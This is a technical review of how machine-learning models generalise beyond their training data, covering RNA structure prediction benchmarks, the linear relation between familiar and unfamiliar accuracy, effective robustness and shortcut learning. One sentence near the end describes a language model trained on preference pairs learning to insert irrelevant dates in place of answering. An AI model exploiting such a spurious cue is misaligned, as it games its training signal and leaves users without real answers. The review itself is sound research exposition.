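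Networks trained on sequences of 70 nucleotides also predicted too many pairs in longer RNAs. The true number of pairs in an RNA grows in proportion to its length, but the networks marked a roughly constant share of all possible pairs, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the length. Doubling the length therefore roughly doubled the true pairs and quadrupled the predicted ones.

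### Qiu's three levels of similarity

These studies compared familiar data with unfamiliar data, and Qiu also measured performance in between. He built a series of networks called SeqFold2D, with 16,000 to 3.5 million parameters, and tested them at three levels of similarity between training and test RNAs. The loosest test set excludes only sequences identical to a training RNA, the next excludes those more than 80% identical to one, and the strictest excludes every family that appears in the training data.

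In the most lenient test, Qiu split 20,118 RNAs from a single database at random. Scores rose with model size, and a network with 960,000 parameters reached an F1 of about 0.985 on its training set and 0.97 on unseen sequences. The physics-based programs scored much lower. But when Qiu trained on that database and tested on ArchiveII, which contains almost the same families in different proportions, every learned model's score fell by between 8% and nearly 40%. For one SeqFold2D network, the drop was about 5% on tRNA and 41% on 16S ribosomal RNA, so having a family in the training data did not guarantee good predictions for it.

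The 80% filter reduced the database from 20,118 sequences to 3,122, so a fall in scores might reflect the loss of data. To check, Qiu drew 3,122 sequences at random from the unfiltered set. A network trained on those scored 0.939 on held-back data from the same set, while a network trained and tested on the filtered sequences scored 0.905. Both sets were the same size, so some of the high scores at the loosest level had come from near-duplicates.

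On bpRNA, with the same 80% filter, the largest network scored 0.903 on its training data and 0.665 on its test data. Both scores were the highest anyone had reported, and the gap between them was the largest of any model Qiu tested.

The ranking changed at the strictest level, where Qiu merged two databases, held out each of nine families in turn, and retrained the models each time. The physics-based programs generally scored highest on the held-out family, the older statistical programs slightly lower, and the deep networks lowest. A network he trained on tRNA alone scored between 0.03 and 0.1 on every other family. Qiu could not reproduce the published scores of MXfold2 and UFold when he retrained them, so his figures for those two are only a rough guide.

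Qiu reports an inverse correlation between performance and generalisability, where performance means the F1 score on the training set. In each experiment that held out a family, the learned models that fitted their training RNAs best tended to do worst on that family. This is a warning about fitting training data very closely, but it does not mean that models with high scores on unseen RNAs from familiar families do badly on new families.

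He also estimated how similar a training RNA must be to a test RNA to help the model predict its structure. He aligned each of 433 test RNAs with all 3,122 training RNAs and computed percent identity as the number of matching nucleotides divided by the average length of the two sequences. For each test RNA, he averaged the model's F1 on the training RNAs above a chosen identity, weighting closer relatives more heavily, and compared that average with the model's F1 on the test RNA. The two scores are almost equal when the cut-off is near 100%, but the test score falls further below the training average as the cut-off is lowered. The decline levels off near 40% identity, where the ratio of test F1 to the training average is no better than for the whole training set. RNAs from different families are typically less than 20% identical. The 40% figure would shift with another dataset or definition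 of identity.

A network that generalises poorly would still be useful if it could flag its unreliable predictions. Qiu estimated uncertainty from SeqFold2D's own pair probabilities and compared it with the actual F1. Lower uncertainty went with better predictions when F1 was above 0.8. Below 0.8 the relation vanished or reversed, so the estimate failed on the RNAs for which a user would need it.

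### The PGscore

Qiu proposed a single number to balance fit and transfer. The PGscore is the harmonic mean of P, the F1 on the training set, and G, the test F1 divided by the training F1:

PGscore = 2PG / (P + G)

Neither P nor G is enough by itself. A program that guesses at random does equally badly everywhere, so its G is near 1 and its P near 0. A program that only memorises its training set has a P of 1 and a G near 0. Both programs get a PGscore near zero. The largest network on bpRNA has a P of 0.903 and a G of 0.665/0.903, or 0.736, which gives a PGscore of 0.81. By this measure, the deep networks ranked first when training and test RNAs came from the same mixture of families, but below the statistical and physics-based programs on held-out families.

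The PGscore is a poor guide for choosing a program, though. P times G is the test F1, T, so the PGscore equals 2T / (P + T/P). For a given T, it is highest when P equals the square root of T. A hypothetical model that scores 0.95 in training and 0.50 on the test has a PGscore of 0.68. Another that scores 0.70 in training and 0.49 on the test has a PGscore of 0.70, so it ranks higher despite its lower test score. A lower training score doesn't help a user who wants to fold new RNAs, so they would do better to compare T directly.

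### RiNALMo and the dispute over language models

Penić, Vlašić and colleagues (2024), in *RiNALMo*, reported that a large language model had overcome the problem. RiNALMo has 650 million parameters and learned from 36 million unlabelled RNA sequences. Penić and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight ArchiveII families and tested it on the ninth, using the splits from Szikszai and colleagues. They did the same with RNA-FM, an earlier language model of about 100 million parameters. The table adds the size of each family:

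| Held-out family | RNAs | RNAstructure | RiNALMo | RNA-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5S rRNA | 1,283 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| SRP RNA | 918 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| tRNA | 557 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| tmRNA | 462 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| RNase P RNA | 454 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Group I intron | 74 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 16S rRNA | 67 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Telomerase RNA | 35 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
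| 23S rRNA | 15 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Mean | | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

RiNALMo outperformed RNAstructure on eight of the nine families, often by a wide margin, but failed on telomerase RNA. Penić and colleagues could not explain the failure, but noted that telomerase RNAs are the longest in the collection.

These families were only partly new to RiNALMo. Its 36 million pretraining sequences came from RNAcentral, Rfam and other databases, which cover all nine families, so the model had very probably seen many of their sequences without the structures. Even before fine-tuning, its embeddings mostly grouped RNAs by family. But exposure alone does not produce good predictions, since RNA-FM also trained on RNAcentral and averaged only 0.30.

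*Comprehensive benchmarking of large language models for RNA secondary structure prediction* compares six language models under identical conditions, freezing each model and training the same small network on its embeddings. With one ArchiveII family held out at a time, the best two models, RiNALMo and ERNIE-RNA, beat the physics-based program on four families, roughly tied with it on two and lost to it on three. On 23S rRNA, both scored about 0.60, against 0.74 for the physics-based program. RiNALMo had led on that family when fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may account for some of the difference.

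The same study ran the models on test sets that were progressively less similar to the training data. These are median F1 scores:

| Test set | RiNALMo | ERNIE-RNA | Physics-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchiveII, random split | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| bpRNA, below 80% identity | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| bpRNA-new, new families | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

ERNIE-RNA's gain over the physics-based program shrinks from 34 points to 15, and then to zero on RNAs from new families. RiNALMo's gain shrinks from 34 points to 11, and on new families it scores 23 points below the physics-based program.

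All six language models also scored below 0.40 on a set of 62 high-resolution structures, while the physics-based program scored 0.67. This result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar data, because the prediction network was trained on only 150 structures, which came from the same source as the test set.

Recent reviews repeat both findings. *From rules to foundation models* reports that RiNALMo generalises to new families, but adds that the advantage of larger models depends on the family and the evaluation protocol. According to *The DNA dialect*, language models often do worse than classical folding methods on new families.

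### RNAs that belong to no family

ArchiveII's nine families are among the most studied RNAs, so holding one out of training may not imitate a truly new RNA. *Deep Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Determination* (Szikszai et al., 2026) introduces a more realistic test, Archive-NoFam, made up of 89 experimentally determined structures with no detectable relative in Rfam. They cover 47 categories, including 18 types of aptamer (short RNAs that bind a particular molecule), ribozymes and CRISPR guide RNAs.

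The researchers averaged the scores within each category, so that a category with many structures would not dominate, and left out structures that overlapped with the programs' training data. The mean F1 scores were:

| Program | Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EternaFold | Energy-style weights learned from data | 0.758 |
| MXfold2 | Deep network combined with Turner energies | 0.742 |
| RNA-FM | Language model | 0.710 |
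| SPOT-RNA | Deep network | 0.702 |
| RiNALMo | Language model | 0.544 |

RNAstructure and RNAfold fell between RNA-FM and MXfold2. In paired tests, RiNALMo was significantly worse than every other program, and the researchers found no other significant differences. They chart precision and recall separately but compare the programs mainly by F1.

On Archive-NoFam, SPOT-RNA and RNA-FM lose the advantage over physics-based methods that deep models show on familiar families. They score slightly lower than the physics-based methods, but the differences could be due to chance. RiNALMo's deficit is too large to be chance, and its lead on familiar RNAs is well documented, so its advantage has reversed. Archive-NoFam covers only unfamiliar families, so the results for familiar families come from other studies with different test sets.

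The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the programs are equally good, because 47 categories are few. If the gap between two programs varied across categories with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.25/√47, or about 0.036, and a true advantage of 0.05 would usually go undetected. The top four programs' scores are only 0.056 apart. SPOT-RNA's position is even less certain, because its developers had trained it on structures from 23 of the 47 categories. It scored 0.743 with those structures included. The researchers left out UFold and E2Efold because earlier work had already shown that they transfer badly, so the results don't describe deep networks in general.

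The hardest result to explain is that the two language models rank in opposite orders on two tests meant to measure performance on new families. RiNALMo beat RNA-FM by 0.72 to 0.30 on held-out ArchiveII families, but RNA-FM beat RiNALMo by 0.710 to 0.544 on Archive-NoFam. Penić and colleagues fine-tuned the models on eight families for the first test, whereas the versions tested on Archive-NoFam were trained on bpRNA's much broader collection. ArchiveII's families are also large and well represented in RiNALMo's unlabelled data, while many Archive-NoFam molecules are synthetic or rare. Nobody has yet shown whether either difference explains the reversal. Archive-NoFam is the closer match for someone choosing a program to fold a designed RNA.

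### What built-in thermodynamics changes

MXfold2 was the best deep model on Archive-NoFam and the only one to score above the physics-based programs, though by a margin well within chance. Its network computes four kinds of folding score, which the model adds to the measured Turner energies before using dynamic programming to choose the structure. During training, a penalty called thermodynamic regularisation keeps the learned scores close to the physical ones. The Turner energies still contribute to the prediction when an RNA is unlike any in the training data.

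Adding thermodynamics to a model is not enough to make it generalise to new families. The simple model that Szikszai and colleagues built in 2022 also passed its output to RNAstructure, and it made RNAstructure's predictions worse on every held-out family. MXfold2 did little better on the same test, scoring 0.51 against 0.50. The published version of MXfold2 did better on Archive-NoFam, probably in large part because its training data were more diverse. So far, thermodynamic terms have brought a deep model level with RNAfold and RNAstructure on new RNAs, but not clearly ahead of them.

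Simpler constraints also help. Qiu found that a clean-up step that removes chemically unlikely pairs and sharp turns raised UFold's score by about 2% on the training database and about 4% on ArchiveII. *Differentiable RNA Secondary Structure Extraction for Deep Learning* (September 2026) goes further, stating that no existing deep model has been shown to generalise sufficiently without heavy thermodynamic constraints. Penić and colleagues could dispute this with their results on eight of their nine families, but the Archive-NoFam result makes that argument much harder to sustain.

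MXfold2's dynamic programming rules out pseudoknots, which occur in roughly 40% of RNAs. An unconstrained network can predict them, but this helps little if the predictions are wrong. When Flamm and colleagues trained a network only on structures without pseudoknots, it still predicted crossing pairs in 975 of 2,000 test sequences, each 100 nucleotides long.

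## Does a higher score on familiar data predict a higher score on unfamiliar data?

In most published comparisons it does, often so closely that a model's score on familiar data is enough to estimate its score on unfamiliar data. The RNA results look like an exception to this pattern, but most of the comparisons cover mild shifts and models trained on the same data. Researchers who tested stronger shifts or models trained on different data have found datasets where models that score higher on familiar data score lower on unfamiliar data.

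### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the regular pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and varied the amount of training data and the length of training. They tested each model on held-out images from its training distribution (ID) and images from a different one (OOD), then plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

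When each model's score on unfamiliar data was plotted against its score on familiar data, the points fell close to a straight line. For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected by the same procedure, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on the newer set (R² = 0.996). For 162 models trained on satellite photographs and tested on photographs from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. More training data from the same source, or longer training, moved a model along the line but not off it. The models were still less accurate on the new images than on the familiar ones.

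The pattern failed in a few cases, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model must detect tumours. Its OOD images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

The line is straightest on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so going from 60% to 61% adds about 0.03 to the probit, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds about 0.27.

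A simplified case shows where the probit comes from. Suppose two classes of data form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ separates them. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit undoes Φ and leaves a ratio of signal to noise. Now suppose that the new data multiply the distance between the clouds by α and the spread by γ, and also shift the centres in a random direction. In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so that last change hardly matters, and

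Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

Miller and colleagues simulated this with α = 0.7 and γ = 1. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data falls to 91.9% on unfamiliar data, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so the gap between them grows from 13.6 points to 16.1. This result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. If the data move along a direction that some classifiers rely on more than others, the linear relationship no longer holds.

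All of that evidence concerns images. For text, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a task in which a program finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They built new test sets by the original procedure but from other sources, and also answered about 1,000 questions from each themselves:

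| Source of the new passages | Average fall in F1, models | Average fall in F1, humans | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Humans' scores fell only slightly, so the new questions were probably not much harder, and most of the models' losses probably came from the shift. Even so, a one-point lead on SQuAD corresponded to a lead of about 1.36 points on Amazon reviews, the least familiar source. Gains therefore grew under the shift, the opposite of what happened with RNA.

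A larger survey found mostly the same pattern. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman et al., 2022) compared over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in many cases in-distribution performance alone determined out-of-distribution performance. The exceptions included models that answered from instructions or a few worked examples, which were more robust to distribution shift than fully fine-tuned models.

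### Distance above the line

If the line predicts most of a model's OOD score, a high OOD score may only reflect a high ID score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness, the distance of a model above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same acc₁.

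Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model C scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model D scores 90% and 76%. To compute each model's effective robustness, ρ, we assume that ordinary models lie on a line where the probit of the shifted accuracy equals the probit of the standard accuracy minus 0.4. For C, the probit of 0.80 is 0.84, subtracting 0.4 gives 0.44, and Φ(0.44) is 0.67, so ρ is 75 − 67, or +8 points. For D, the same steps give 1.28, 0.88 and 0.81, so ρ is 76 − 81, or −5 points.

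D is still slightly more accurate on the shifted test, so effective robustness is no guide to which model to use. Taori and colleagues found real cases where effective robustness and accuracy on shifted data disagree. Image models trained to withstand deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +6.7 points on one set of video frames, but their accuracy there was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same designs without this training.

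Models that all lie on one rising line keep the same ranking on the shifted test, so a reversal requires differences in effective robustness. In the example, the line predicts that D will lead C by 14 points on the shifted test, but C's effective robustness is 13 points higher than D's, so D leads by only 1 point. Two more points of effective robustness for C would have reversed the ranking.

Models trained on the same data tend to fall on the same line, but models with a different training history often don't. When Miller and colleagues took classifiers trained only on ImageNet and tested them, unchanged, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and its replicas, the classifiers formed a separate line with smaller losses in accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions, and the only change that raised ρ on several natural shifts was training on more diverse data. *Data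 Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged.

That partly reconciles the line with the reversals described so far. RNAstructure and SPOT-RNA draw on different kinds of data, as do GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned RoBERTa, so there is little reason to expect either pair to fall on the same line.

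### Why mild shifts keep the ranking

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives a simple example of how accuracy on a new test set can be a linear function of accuracy on the original. Suppose both test sets mix easy and hard images, but the share of hard images rises from 10% in the original to 30% in the new one. Suppose also that every model's error rate is three times as high on hard images as on easy ones. A model that gets 95% of the easy images right gets 85% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy falls from 94% to 92%. A model that gets 90% of the easy images right gets 70% of the hard ones, so its accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. If new accuracy is plotted against original accuracy, every other such model lies on the straight line through those two points. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a description of real test sets.

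Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove that models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data must lie close to a line if two conditions hold, both of which researchers can check. The first is that a stronger model gets right nearly everything that a weaker one does. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger wrong on less than 9% of images, and for 76% of pairs the figure was below 5%. The second is that the shift is small enough that no combination of right and wrong answers across any three models becomes much more or less common.

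Neither condition is enough alone. In one of their constructed examples, two models have accuracies of 60% and 70% and make errors independently. A shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can reverse their order, changing the scores to 64.6% and 57.3%. The second model's lead is the share of items only it gets right minus the share only the first gets right, which is 28% minus 18% on the familiar data and 18.4% minus 25.7% after the shift. Real ImageNet models leave much less room for a reversal, because the weaker model gets few items right that the stronger one misses, so a shift has few such items to make more common.

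Mania and Sra's result covers mild shifts, and most of the benchmarks that show the linear trend involve mild shifts. ImageNetV2 was designed to replicate ImageNet, and even the questions about Amazon passages were written using the same procedure as SQuAD's. The proof does not cover a new RNA family, or two programs that fail on different molecules.

### Better on familiar data, worse elsewhere

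Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the opposite pattern. They began with Camelyon17, the tissue images on which Miller and colleagues had found no linear trend. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting parameters and other random elements of training. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers.

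Within each copy, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Nearly all of this came from the number of epochs, and the retraining seed made little difference. The range of ID accuracy was narrow, so the trend was sometimes hard to see. Teney and colleagues therefore trained more classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes those trained together to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range, and in some plots OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

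Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns, in which higher scores on familiar data went with lower scores on unfamiliar data, on four of five further datasets. In the text example, BERT-tiny, a very small language model, had to assign the abstracts of arXiv preprints to one of 172 categories. The familiar and unfamiliar abstracts came from different periods. Teney and colleagues trained the model in several standard ways, with ten seeds for each, and scored it after every epoch. The epochs that scored best on the familiar period were not those that scored best on the unfamiliar one, and this trade-off appeared both within each training method and between methods.

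They also list cases that earlier researchers had published without commenting on them. In results by Gokhale and colleagues, ID and OOD scores moved in opposite directions on three language-inference benchmarks, where the shifts were severe, but moved together on question answering, where the shifts were milder.

Teney and colleagues argue that the earlier studies sampled too narrow a set of models. Researchers usually vary the architecture, but different architectures often learn similar things. They also tend to train every model for a fixed number of epochs, or to keep only the checkpoint with the best ID score, which discards the models that would reveal a trade-off. When Teney and colleagues replotted their own Camelyon17 data with only the ten-epoch classifiers and all ten copies of the network together, the downward pattern disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical strip,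 with nearly equal ID accuracy and widely different OOD accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported in an earlier study.

This criticism is convincing for Camelyon17, but it does not refute the linear relationship in general. Miller and colleagues scored networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10 and its replica, and the points stayed on the line with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on several other pairs of datasets, including the satellite photographs. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common the inverse pattern is.

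One suggestion is that the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on the size of the shift. The two rise together under mild shifts, become uncorrelated under larger ones, and move in opposite directions under still larger ones, until no model does well on the new data. This ordering is informal, and without an independent measure of a shift's severity, it can't be used to predict which case applies. Other factors probably matter too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to turn the correlation negative, and shortcuts in the training data can have the same effect.

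### A line that hides its opposite

Even where the line holds for a whole test set, it may fail for a large part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a procedure for finding such parts. The paper's text example is CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a program must label as toxic or not. The familiar and unfamiliar comments differ in the demographic groups involved.

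Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 text models, most of them relatives of BERT, and recorded whether each model classified each of the 52,823 OOD comments correctly. OODSelect then picks a fixed number of these comments to make the correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the chosen comments as low as possible. There are too many subsets to try every one, so the procedure gives each comment a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, and penalises weights whose total differs from the required number of comments.

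These are the resulting correlations (Pearson's R, which runs from −1 to 1), with two other ways of choosing the same number of comments for comparison:

| Comments chosen | OODSelect | Random choice | Comments that most models get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 25,000 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on 25,000 of the comments, 47% of the total. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less sensitive to a few extreme ones, was weaker at −0.73 but still clearly negative.

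A subset of comments chosen to show a negative correlation will show one. For any two models, if we keep only the comments that the weaker one gets right and the stronger one gets wrong, the stronger model scores zero. With tens of thousands of comments to choose from, a search could easily find a negative correlation that holds only for the models used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models. They use 60% to choose the comments, 20% to tune the procedure and the remaining 20%, about 140 models, to compute the reported correlations. The models in the table were therefore not used to select the comments on which they did badly.

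This answers much of the objection, because the negative correlation would have vanished on new models if the search had only exploited chance patterns. The comparison columns rule out two other explanations. The correlation stays strongly positive on a random half of the comments, so the smaller test set does not cause the reversal. Choosing the hardest comments does not cause it either. The correlation is zero on the hardest 5,000, presumably because nearly every model gets nearly all of them wrong, and it is as positive on the hardest 25,000 as on the full set.

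But the held-out models are not independent of the others. They learned from the same comments and belong to the same architecture families, and Mania and Sra showed how much the errors of such models overlap. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays, the dataset with the strongest inverse pattern, using architecture families not used in the selection. The correlation changed in strength but stayed negative. Vision-language models that had not trained on the familiar images had positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00, on the subsets that OODSelect had chosen from the image datasets. The inverse pattern therefore seems to come from what models learn from the familiar data rather than from something odd about the chosen images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading the positive correlations as robustness, since both sets of images may have been equally new, or equally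 familiar, to those models.

The procedure also selects and scores the same comments, so the split does not test whether the result holds for new ones. It shows that models that score higher on familiar data do worse on a large, stable group of comments, but not that a new batch from a real website would resemble that group. A user who received the full mixture would still do best with the model that led on familiar data. A stronger test would be to describe the group in words, collect new comments that fit the description and check whether the ranking reverses again. Such descriptions are difficult to write, and when Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models propose them for the photograph collections, the results were inconsistent.

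The hidden group also varies in size, covering about three quarters of the unfamiliar chest X-rays but only 6% of the images in PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs.

### From one unfamiliar test set to another

All the comparisons so far treat "unfamiliar" as a single condition, but a model may score above the line on one OOD set and below it on the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested this with natural language inference in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned openly available language models from three families (OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM), of up to about 32 billion parameters, on 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the other seven inference sets in their collection. They reduced the task to two answers, so guessing scores 50%.

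These are some of the accuracies after fine-tuning on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 94.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |
| OPT-30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| SmolLM 3B | 97.3 | 90.5 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 76.3 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

Whether a gain on familiar data survives, grows or reverses on unfamiliar data depends on which unfamiliar test set the researcher chooses. OPT-30B would seem to generalise well if it were tested only on MNLI, where it scores 86.0%, but it scores 49.7% on PAWS, which is chance. PAWS consists of sentence pairs built to share most of their words whether or not they mean the same. OLMo2 32B leads OPT-30B by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 19.9 on PAWS, but trails it by 16.1 on SciTail, which is drawn from science exam questions. Even the smallest OPT model, the weakest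 of the four models on SNLI, beats OLMo2 32B on SciTail by more than 13 points.

Comparisons between models mix several influences, since the models differ in size, age and overall quality. Boglioni and colleagues therefore followed each model through its own fine-tuning and scored it at many checkpoints. Scores on two OOD sets will often rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task, so they removed the part that ID performance predicts. For each OOD set d they fitted a smooth curve fᵈ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and took what was left at each checkpoint t:

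eᵈ(t) = OOD scoreᵈ(t) − fᵈ(ID score(t))

This residual is effective robustness again, measured against the model's own training history instead of against other models. The partial correlation between two OOD sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(eᵈ¹, eᵈ²)

A value near 1 means that when the model does better than expected on one set, it does so on the other too, while a value near −1 means that it does worse on the other. If robustness were a general property of a model, most values would be high and positive.

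Correlations between scores on different test sets showed no stable pattern across models, sizes or training sets. For models fine-tuned on MNLI, the partial correlation between scores on PAWS and RTE, a general inference set, was 0.48 for OPT-30B, −0.99 for the smallest OLMo2 model and 0.29 for the largest OLMo2 model.

Some of this variation is probably noise. Each figure is based on three training runs, and the fitted curves predicted some OOD sets poorly. Several OPT models stay close to 50% on PAWS and on two or three of the other sets, so their residuals there may be little more than random variation around chance. Boglioni and colleagues also studied only one task, and could not establish whether the pre-training data included the test sets. These weaknesses make any single value doubtful, but they are not evidence that success on one unfamiliar set carries over to others.

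SmolLM, the newest of the three families, came closest to consistent behaviour, with higher average partial correlations than an OPT model of similar size. Its partial correlations were positive for all 21 pairs of out-of-distribution sets after fine-tuning on MNLI, but 9 of the 21 were negative when the same model was fine-tuned on SNLI, a different training set for the same task.

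## Why can the same habit help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer well in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A model that relies on one does well where the cue works and badly where it fails. The same model can therefore show a gain on familiar data and a smaller gain, or a loss, on unfamiliar data.

### Two cues with numbers

Suppose a classifier answers yes or no and can use two cues. The stable cue gives the right answer in 85% of cases, whatever the source of the data. The shortcut gives the right answer in 95% of cases in the training distribution, 88% in a neighbouring one and 40% in a distant one. Model B always follows the stable cue. Model A follows the shortcut on a share q of cases, picked without regard to which cue is right, and the stable cue on the rest. If the shortcut is right in r% of cases, A's accuracy is

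(1 − q) × 85 + q × r = 85 + q(r − 85)

so A's gain over B is q(r − 85) points:

| | Familiar data | Neighbouring data | Distant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cue is right | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Shortcut is right | 95% | 88% | 40% |
| Gain of A over B | +10q | +3q | −45q |
| Gain if q = 0.4 | +4 | +1.2 | −18 |

For every point A gains on familiar data, it loses 4.5 points on distant data, whatever the value of q. A is therefore the worse choice when more than about 18% of cases come from the distant source and the rest from the familiar one.

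The same arithmetic can also produce the usual pattern, in which models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on unfamiliar data. Suppose q stays at 0.4 and a better model reads the stable cue correctly in 87% of cases instead of 85%. Its accuracy rises by 1.2 points on all three datasets. Familiar and distant scores will therefore rise together across models that differ mainly in how well they read the stable cue, but will be inversely correlated across models that differ mainly in q. Real models probably differ in both ways.

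*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with nearly the same design. An object's shape predicted its label equally well in training and in the shifted test data, while its colour matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, a model trained in the ordinary way approached 99% accuracy on the training data, but its test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. Colour alone would have given 2% on the test data, so the trained model still used shape somewhat.

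### Why training favours the shortcut

Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on the training data, where the shortcut in the example is right more often than the stable cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives how much each cue counts in logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted cues. If the cues err independently and training data are unlimited, each cue gets a vote equal to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of training cases in which the cue is right. The stable cue's vote is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and the shortcut's is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The classifier therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, so q is 1 and it scores 95%, 88% and 40%.

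Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, meaning that the rule that scores best on familiar data is not the one that scores best on unfamiliar data. More examples from the same source don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the shortcut's 95% success rate on that source.

In underspecification, by contrast, several rules fit the training data equally well. If the shortcut were right in 85% of training cases, like the stable cue, a model that used either one would get the same score on familiar data. Their scores on distant data could still differ by 45 points, and which rule a model learns might depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes how this ambiguity could arise when a language model learns from pairs of good and bad answers. If the good answers nearly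 always contain an irrelevant date and the bad ones never do, the model may learn to insert dates instead of answering the question.

When several rules fit the training data, learning tends to favour the simplest. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an idealised learner that picks the fitting rule with the shortest description. Its task is to accept strings with some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four symbols, and only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits perfectly and can be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects 000111. Real networks do not search for the shortest description, but Sanyal and colleagues cite several studies in which networks learned the easiest cues and neglected more complex ones.

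Even a stable cue that is always right does not fully protect a model from relying on a shortcut. In Alavi's analysis, if the shortcut is also always right in training, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) gives weight to both, and more to whichever produces the larger signal in the input. The model can therefore rely more on a strong shortcut than on a faint stable cue.

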